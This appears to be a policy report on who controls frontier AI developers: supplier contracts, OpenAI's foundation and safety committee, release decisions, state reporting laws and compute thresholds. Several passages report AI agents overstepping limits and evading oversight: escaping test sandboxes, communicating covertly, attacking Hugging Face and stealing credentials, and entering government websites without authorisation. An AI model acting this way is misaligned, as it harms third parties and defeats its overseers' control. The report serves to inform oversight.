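American securities law lets a company black out terms in the contracts it files with a prospectus if it treats those terms as private or confidential and they aren't material, meaning that a reasonable investor wouldn't consider them important (Regulation S-K, Item 601(b)(10)(iv)). The company decides which terms qualify and doesn't need permission in advance, but the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission can ask for the full text and challenge the decision.

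According to Rijo, the terms Anthropic withheld include the price of each pod of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, and several of the prices at which investments convert into shares. The chip prices would help fairly little in judging suppliers' influence, but the revenue targets would help more because they determine how close Google is to being able to defer its funding.

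Conversion prices determine how much of the company a lender could end up owning. If $42 billion of notes converted at $83 a share, the price in the stock offering, their holder would get a little under 3% of Anthropic. At half that price, the holder would get more than 5%.

The rule protects people who buy shares, whose concerns may differ from a regulator's. An investor may not care about the exact revenue target if Anthropic has always beaten it comfortably, but a regulator trying to work out whether Google could put pressure on Anthropic would want to know it early on.

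Companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. If Broadcom's prices were public, its other customers would demand the same terms, and Anthropic's rivals could estimate how much capacity it will have and when. Publishing prices could even weaken competition, because a few large cloud companies may find it easier to avoid undercutting one another if they can see each other's prices. But a regulator could see the terms in confidence, as with owners' names.

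### Relationships that only one side names

Many of Anthropic's suppliers are listed companies, so an official could try to fill the gaps by reading their filings too. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two sets of documents and identified 18 relationships, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company separately. Both companies named each other in only four of them. Only Anthropic named the other company in eight, including one with Nvidia, and only the other company named Anthropic in four. In the remaining two, neither named the other.

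Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. Alphabet, Google's parent, calls Anthropic "a private company" in its filings. These omissions don't necessarily break any rule. Suppliers mostly named Anthropic when its business was large relative to their own revenue, and Anthropic's business with Alphabet, at $16.5 billion a year, is only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue.

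The sections of Anthropic's prospectus meant to disclose insiders' dealings also revealed little about Amazon and Google. Anthropic defined its principal shareholders and related parties by their voting shares, so the two companies, which held non-voting stock, fell outside both categories. Outsiders had even less information before the filing. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) could only estimate Amazon's stake, in the mid-to-high teens in percent, and knew Google's mainly from court documents.

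Even when two companies disclose the same investment, their figures can differ. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Some difference is normal because lenders and borrowers value debt differently, but neither company has explained the $15.7 billion gap.

OpenAI doesn't file disclosures of this kind because it is still private. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of OpenAI compute contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of that money OpenAI is bound to spend. The Microsoft commitment dates from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new compute. In effect, OpenAI promised to keep buying heavily from Microsoft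 in exchange for the freedom to use other suppliers.

The clearest public terms of OpenAI's chip deals come from AMD, a publicly traded supplier. In October 2025, AMD announced that OpenAI would install enough AMD chips to draw six gigawatts of power. The deal also lets OpenAI gain a stake in its supplier. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares, roughly a tenth of the company, for one cent each as it installs the chips and AMD's share price rises. Nvidia's plans were less firm. In September 2025, it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips, but the investment OpenAI announced the following February was $30 billion.

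### When does dependence become control?

A developer can depend on a supplier without being controlled by it. Dependence starts to look like control when the supplier can make the developer change an important decision by threatening consequences that would be worse for the developer than giving in. The supplier must also be able to carry out the threat without doing itself too much harm.

Suppose Google asked Anthropic to delay a model that would compete with Gemini. If Google could only hold back $10 billion, Anthropic could refuse and pay its bills from its own cash, but it would probably have to take the request seriously if Google could legally stop supplying chips. There is no public evidence that Google has made such a request. To judge suppliers' influence, an official would need to know when each one may suspend service, as well as how much Anthropic spends.

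SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic, has one of the strongest known contractual rights held by a supplier. It will be able to end its contract to provide Anthropic with computing capacity on 90 days' notice. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity it promised, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire monthly bill for computing and infrastructure last summer. Replacing that much capacity in three months would be very hard.

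Seriously harming Anthropic would be expensive for both Amazon and SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI. SpaceX can easily leave its contract, but it needs the money. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals 63% of SpaceX's revenue, compared with 39% of Broadcom's, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. Amazon would hardly miss Anthropic's payments, but at the end of September it valued its investment in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

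Exclusivity makes a supplier much more powerful because the developer can't buy from anyone else. It was an important part of the CMA's finding that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI. Minimum spending commitments have a milder effect. Anthropic may use any cloud it likes, but if its spending with Google falls below the minimum, it generally has to pay Google the difference.

Switching suppliers is slow even when the contract allows it. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its systems to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that it was still moving them 17 months later. Software written for one type of chip often needs rewriting for another. Nvidia's and Amazon's programming tools, for instance, each work only with the company's own chips.

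Finding extra capacity quickly is possible but expensive. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. This was one of the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million. A supplier that left could therefore cost Anthropic a lot of money, but couldn't shut it down.

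Anthropic's best protection is to have several suppliers. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, and argues that this makes its service more resilient. Larch would keep only a tenth of its capacity if it lost its present provider. If it bought a third of its compute from each of three providers, it would keep two-thirds after losing one.

An AI developer benefits less from having several suppliers if they all depend on the same company. According to Tom's Hardware, Google designs its TPUs, Broadcom prepares the designs for manufacturing, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips. Broadcom does similar work on OpenAI's own chips. TSMC also makes Nvidia's chips, so if Anthropic moved its work from Google's chips to Nvidia's, it would depend less on Google and Broadcom but just as much on TSMC, whose investment arm bought Anthropic shares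 in November.

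## Who decides whether a powerful model is released?

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated stand-in decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A group of internal safety experts advises him, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, can overrule him.

Outsiders know a fair amount about that committee because OpenAI needed two state attorneys general not to object to its October 2025 restructuring, and they put their conditions in writing.

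### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI started as a non-profit, which later set up a business under its control. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that non-profit status had made it difficult to raise capital and to pay staff in shares. So OpenAI decided to turn the business into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have opposed the plan. They let it go ahead in return for concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, counted 20 of them.

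The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of what the public knows. The foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the business's directors, and the power to remove them. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but its holders have almost no votes.) The business needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or create most kinds of new shares that would carry a vote on directors. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up its Class N stock.

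Accounts differ on who can dismiss a director. State AG Report, summarising Delaware's conditions, describes the foundation's authority to appoint and remove directors as exclusive. Not For Private Gain describes the foundation's right to remove them as non-exclusive, and California's wording supports this, since it uses "sole" only for appointments. If other shareholders can also dismiss directors, they might be able to remove one who kept delaying profitable models, though the foundation would still choose the replacement.

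In decisions about safety and security, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They can't weigh shareholders' financial interests, although directors of a public benefit corporation normally must. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the business but can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

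California's attorney general also gained some rights to information. OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract that grants the committee its approval right, and must give notice before materially changing the committee's authority. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a proposal at the foundation's expense.

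The memorandum doesn't require notice before a release. The attorney general therefore knows who has the legal authority to stop a model, but may find out how they used that authority only by asking afterwards. The state also approved the restructuring while "expressly and solely relying upon" information and promises from OpenAI.

### How much of OpenAI the foundation owns

OpenAI's foundation held about 26% of the business after the restructuring, and Stokel-Walker still gave that figure in November 2026. In between, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous reconstruction of OpenAI's share register, put the foundation's stake at 25.8% after that round and Microsoft's at 26.79%, down from 32.5%. Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain* reports that the Microsoft figure is consistent with the company's own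 filings.

The foundation's leaked figure is higher than expected, probably because the foundation also has rights to receive more shares. New shares normally shrink every existing holder's percentage in the same proportion, and if the foundation's stake had shrunk as much as Microsoft's, it would be about 21.4%. At the end of 2025, the foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Counting those rights as shares would raise 21.4% to roughly 25.5%, close to the leaked figure.

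OpenAI has since reportedly raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). At that valuation, the gap between 21.4% and 25.8% is worth about $55 billion. The gap doesn't affect who appoints the directors, because that power comes from the Class N stock. Microsoft may own slightly more of OpenAI than the foundation does, but it can't appoint anyone to the board.

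### From recommendation to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous models, has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards while still developing it.

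OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews a model's safeguards. It can recommend approving the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI says its leadership then makes the final decision on the recommendation.

If the advisory group wants another month of testing but Altman thinks the model is ready, he can release it under the framework. The Safety and Security Committee can stop him, but only if it hears about the disagreement in time and understands it well enough to take the advisory group's side. So the people who decide what the committee sees also have some power over the release.

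OpenAI's handling of its Astra models in 2026 shows how much the public can learn about a real decision. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

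In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. It then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

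These pauses took time and cost OpenAI money, so they are good evidence that somebody there can hold back a release. But the announcements don't identify who did. Altman may have followed his advisers' recommendation, or the foundation's committee may have insisted. An official trying to determine whether the foundation really controls the company would need to know which happened.

Not For Private Gain also criticises the framework itself. OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached Critical, since it didn't specify the safeguards such a model would need. But OpenAI designated Astra as Critical before making that update and, in the group's view, improvised the safeguards. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach and said it would revise the framework.

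There is also some dispute about who does the testing. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### How independent is the safety committee?

When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who was not also on the company's board. The other committee members therefore helped oversee the company's commercial success as well as its safety. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July, and both run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers.

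Directors with two roles are supposed to ignore profit when they deal with safety, but nobody outside the company can check whether they do. OpenAI also hasn't published how it decides what counts as a safety question. If Altman wanted to release a model two weeks early to beat a rival, he might call that a commercial decision, while Kolter might see it as cutting two weeks of testing.

The foundation's wealth could also make its directors reluctant to halt a model. It became the largest charity in the United States through its stake in OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. Even a director with no link to the business might hesitate if the delay would reduce the money available for curing diseases. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be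 dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the foundation mostly giving out grants.

The foundation's board became somewhat more independent in September, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined it. He attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet California's condition that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only the foundation.

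The committee may also lack staff. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to oversee the business. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". But the foundation can get more staff if the committee needs them, because the business must give it the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree.

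The best evidence that the committee uses its authority comes from the same trial. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its questions had held up other models many times. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

It is still unclear what would happen if Altman refused a request to delay a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the power to stop a release from the ability to request a delay, and Kolter described requests that management accepted. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 also had full legal authority, but most of them lost their seats within days. It is also unclear from Kolter's testimony which models the committee delayed, or why. The public might not know about the delays if Musk hadn't sued.

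### What other developers publish

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a demanding test for any company that claims someone can stop it. The company should name that person, say when the arrangement began, provide a number that others can check, and give an example of a stop that somebody has used or tested. OpenAI comes fairly close to passing, with Kolter as the named person and two formal delays as examples.

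The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the decision on models with dangerous capabilities to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust their decision before going ahead, but didn't need either body's approval. Both the chief executive and the officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, were among the company's seven founders. Anthropic has since revised the policy, and its 2026 prospectus doesn't make it much clearer who decides. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a release.

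Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 required "the appropriate corporate governance body" to approve the safety case for a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability, and gave several internal councils as examples. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, left the decision to senior leaders. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 made designated employees responsible for particular risks. A regulator could learn from these documents that a review process existed, but would struggle to name the person who could block a release.

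At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg may have the final say, whatever the formal procedures are. He can replace the whole board, so directors and executives can block a model only if he tolerates it. Elon Musk's voting power at SpaceX, which owns xAI's successor, puts him in a similar position.

### Models that stay inside the company

Outsiders can easily notice a release because customers can use the model and independent researchers can test it. They have nothing comparable to examine during internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside the company before or without releasing it. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

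OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment into three stages, each with its own protections. In 2026 the company had a serious failure at the research stage. It was training and testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in "sandboxes" meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. By 12 May the agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

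The agents then found another way to communicate, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, they carried out over 17,000 actions in a weekend, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI's systems for monitoring the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

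Most of these agents were copies of an unreleased research model, so there was no release for Altman to approve or Kolter to halt. The Safety and Security Committee also oversees development, and its formal powers might have allowed it to stop the tests. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs.

The engineers and managers who chose to keep the tests running were the ones who could have prevented the attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. OpenAI's new procedures now give some of this power to on-call staff. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

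Internal models may be becoming a larger part of the problem. Axios (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

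Axios relied on insiders, who may not represent their colleagues, but the companies' responses were broadly consistent with its account. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. If developers keep their best models to themselves, the power to approve a release will matter less than the power to decide who inside the company may use a model, and for what.

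### What California and New York find out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's forthcoming RAISE Act both require large developers to report some of this. Gluck compares their main provisions.

| Document | California | New York | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required | The public, with redactions |
| Report on a new frontier model | By the time of release | By the time of release | The public, with redactions |
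| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months | Similar duty | State officials |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing it or having good reason to believe it happened | State officials |
| Report of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority |

Both laws focus on catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The safety plan must describe the developer's internal governance and how it reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model. But Gluck's comparison lists no duty to name the person who makes that decision, so a phrase like Google DeepMind's "appropriate corporate governance body" might well satisfy the requirement.

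The public sees only part of what developers report. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or national security, though in California they must describe the redactions as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. The summaries about internal use go to state officials. California's emergency services office will write an annual report on safety incidents for the legislature and the governor, but the report must be anonymised, so lawmakers may not learn which company had an incident.

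Even officials may struggle to share the reports. Narayan suggests that states exchange them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, which wouldn't require new legislation.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much these reporting duties depend on a company recognising what it has seen. Reportable incidents include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased risk. If New York's law had been in force, and OpenAI's staff had known enough on 27 June to reasonably believe that such an incident had occurred, the company would have had to report it by 30 June, before the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July. But staff who thought the tests could continue probably didn't believe they had a reportable incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers saw unauthorised traffic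 in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

Having two sets of rules also complicates enforcement. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The older framework covers internally deployed models and commits OpenAI to stop developing a model at the Critical threshold until it has suitable safeguards. The new one applies largely to externally deployed models. Since California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework, the older one's stronger promises about internal models may be voluntary. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and deliberately goes beyond what the law requires.

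California's ability to enforce even the weaker promises is largely untested. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law basically requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and follow it. Fortune (2026) reported that the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

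OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but called for a stronger version in August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. One expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received it. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

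OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November. It describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Letting evaluators see internal discussions makes it easier to find out who decides whether a model is released. An evaluator could learn that an executive had overruled an advisory group's recommendation against a release, which no public filing would reveal. Evaluators can also examine models that companies never release, if their agreements allow it.

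Governments are less certain to hear about the disagreement. OpenAI could reasonably regard an internal argument about a product as confidential and remove it from the report. Anthropic's right to redact is narrower and seems less likely to cover such an argument. A report that comes out a month after a release also can't affect that release. An evaluator whose agreed scope covers only a model's behaviour may never attend the meeting where executives discuss it.

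The comparison with bank examiners also makes the companies seem more closely supervised than they are. Bank examiners work for regulators that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can't order it to do anything. But stronger supervision may begin this way. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banks first agreed to supervision among themselves, and that legislators made it binding only later.

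### What employees can disclose

Employees can tell officials about decisions that no evaluator saw and no law required the company to report. California protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for going to the attorney general, or use a contract to stop them, if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The developer must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. If a dispute over retaliation reaches court, the developer has the burden of proof. New York's law has no equivalent provisions.

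The protection covers fairly few people. An accountant or executive assistant who learned that Altman had overruled the Safety Advisory Group would not normally qualify, because assessing safety isn't part of their job. A safety researcher would qualify, but OpenAI's rules allow Altman to overrule the group, so doing so would not be a breach by itself. To be protected, the researcher would need to believe that the release was dangerous or that OpenAI had broken its published plan.

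Some employees speak publicly anyway. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads some of its safety testing, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Officials can learn from such statements how worried the staff are, but not who approved a particular model or ignored a particular warning. An employee with the relevant emails could tell them. California's attorney general must report on the disclosures that safety staff make under the law.

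## Can governments measure who has the computing power?

California and New York apply their frontier AI laws only to developers that have used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Computing power looks like the easiest of the six sources of power over a developer to measure, since it comes from physical chips in buildings large enough to see from space. But counting chips doesn't show who has power over them, because as many as four parties can be involved.

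One company may own the chips while another operates the data centre that houses them and a developer rents the capacity. Someone inside the developer then decides whether to use it for training, experiments or answering customers. Under Broadcom's financing deal, for example, a company created for the purpose will own chips that Anthropic rents. The data centre's operator can cut the power, and the chips' owner can take them back when the lease ends, but Anthropic's managers decide what the chips compute.

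Measuring who owns AI compute gives a very different picture of the industry from measuring who uses it. Five big technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI owned almost none, yet Epoch AI estimates that it was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute. The five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the total.

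A regulator who looked only at ownership would therefore miss OpenAI, and would overestimate Google DeepMind's computing power by assuming that it used all of Google's chips. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The usual estimate is:

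training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, trains a model on 100,000 chips. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, utilisation is 40%, and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Training therefore takes 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 3.5 × 10^26, operations. Larch would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 after about three days and the American states' threshold of 10^26 after about 29 days.

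None of the four numbers depends on who owns the chips. Larch would get the same result whether it had bought them all or rented them all from a competitor, so a regulator who knew only that Larch had crossed the threshold would know nothing about its suppliers.

An outsider couldn't tell from the number of chips whether Larch had crossed the threshold, either. If Larch trained for only 20 of the 100 days and used the chips to serve customers for the other 80, its training compute would be about 7 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold. A satellite photograph of the building would look much the same whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

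A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers. The chip is about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so a developer can roughly double its operation count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit, without using more chips or time.

### What a training threshold misses

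Training thresholds became popular when developers mostly improved their models by training them with more compute. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this made regulation fairly simple, because officials could find the most capable models by tracking a scarce resource that only a few companies could afford in bulk.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it uses more compute to do so. Developers usually count that compute as part of running the model, not training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but had almost certainly needed less than 10^26 operations to train. Larch could likewise stay below the threshold by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then use several times as much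 compute to run thousands of copies.

Developers also use their compute for more than training a single model. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and running its products in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So even an exact figure for the compute used to train OpenAI's best model would cover only a small part of the company's computing power.

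It is also hard to say which compute counts as training. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, restart failed runs, and try techniques that don't work. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all the compute used to run it could arguably count. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could settle these questions, but worry that states would settle them differently, so that one state's law would cover a model that another's did not.

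The EU and California may already be measuring training compute differently. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial training data. California's SB 53 expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) but doesn't mention artificial data. A developer close to the threshold would have a reason to prefer a reading that leaves out artificial data.

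But the threshold may soon be too low to matter for the largest developers. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, when it had the equivalent of roughly 1.7 million H100 chips. At Larch's speed and utilisation, OpenAI's whole fleet could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect thresholds to cover the leading models of the next few years but also a growing number of less important ones, which would stretch a small team of officials.

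### What developers must report

The EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which developers their rules cover, but they ask for different information about it. The US federal government briefly asked for more information than any of them.

| Rule | Trigger | What officials learn about compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 operations, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk | That a model has reached the threshold, within two weeks; the amount of training compute, on request | Applies since August 2025 |
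| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | That a developer is covered; no general duty to report the amount | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 and $500 million in revenue | Much the same, though the state office can ask for more | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | Models above 10^26; data centres above 10^20 operations per second | Training plans; who has large computing clusters, where they are and how powerful they are | Revoked in January 2025 |

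The EU's rules are the most informative of those now in force because they require developers to record how much compute they used and give the figure to the AI Office on request. The European Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk. But neither the EU nor the two states expressly require developers to report who owned the chips.

The American order came closer to identifying who had the computing power. Any company that acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster had to report the cluster's location and total capacity, even if the company didn't train models itself. Larch's 100,000 chips have a combined speed of 10^20 operations per second, so they would be right at the reporting threshold. An official could work that out without knowing the chips' utilisation or how long a training run lasted.

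The order also required developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of their most powerful models. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. Together, these requirements would have covered the owner or operator of a cluster and some of the people renting it.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed requiring detailed quarterly reports in September 2024 but hadn't finalized the requirement, so it is hard to judge how well the system would have worked. Still, the federal government had started to collect this information and then chose to stop, as it soon did with information on company ownership.

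Congress hasn't replaced the order. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Later that month, PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covered a separate proposal that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

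### What developers choose to publish

Few developers publish their compute voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company has disclosed enough about one subject. Of these, 34 cover what goes into building a company's flagship model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 89% of the time, and then discussed the rest.

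Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but notes that the criteria changed. The researchers added new subjects and made several existing indicators harder to satisfy, the first changes to the indicators since the Index began in 2023, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

The mix of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers caused a good part of the fall.

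Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Compute was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least, and on average they satisfied 26% of its nine indicators. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell AI mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training run used. Neither company's model is among those that matter most for frontier AI, and IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it.

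Nine of the 13 companies disclosed who provided their compute. The other four (OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney) satisfied none of the compute indicators. The public knows from announcements and contracts which cloud companies supply OpenAI and Anthropic in general, but that doesn't necessarily reveal whose chips trained a particular model.

The Index measures what companies tell the public, and a government may know more. OpenAI could score zero on compute and still have given the figure to the AI Office in confidence. But a legislator or journalist who wanted to check the office's work would have little public information to check it against.

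### Estimating compute from satellite images

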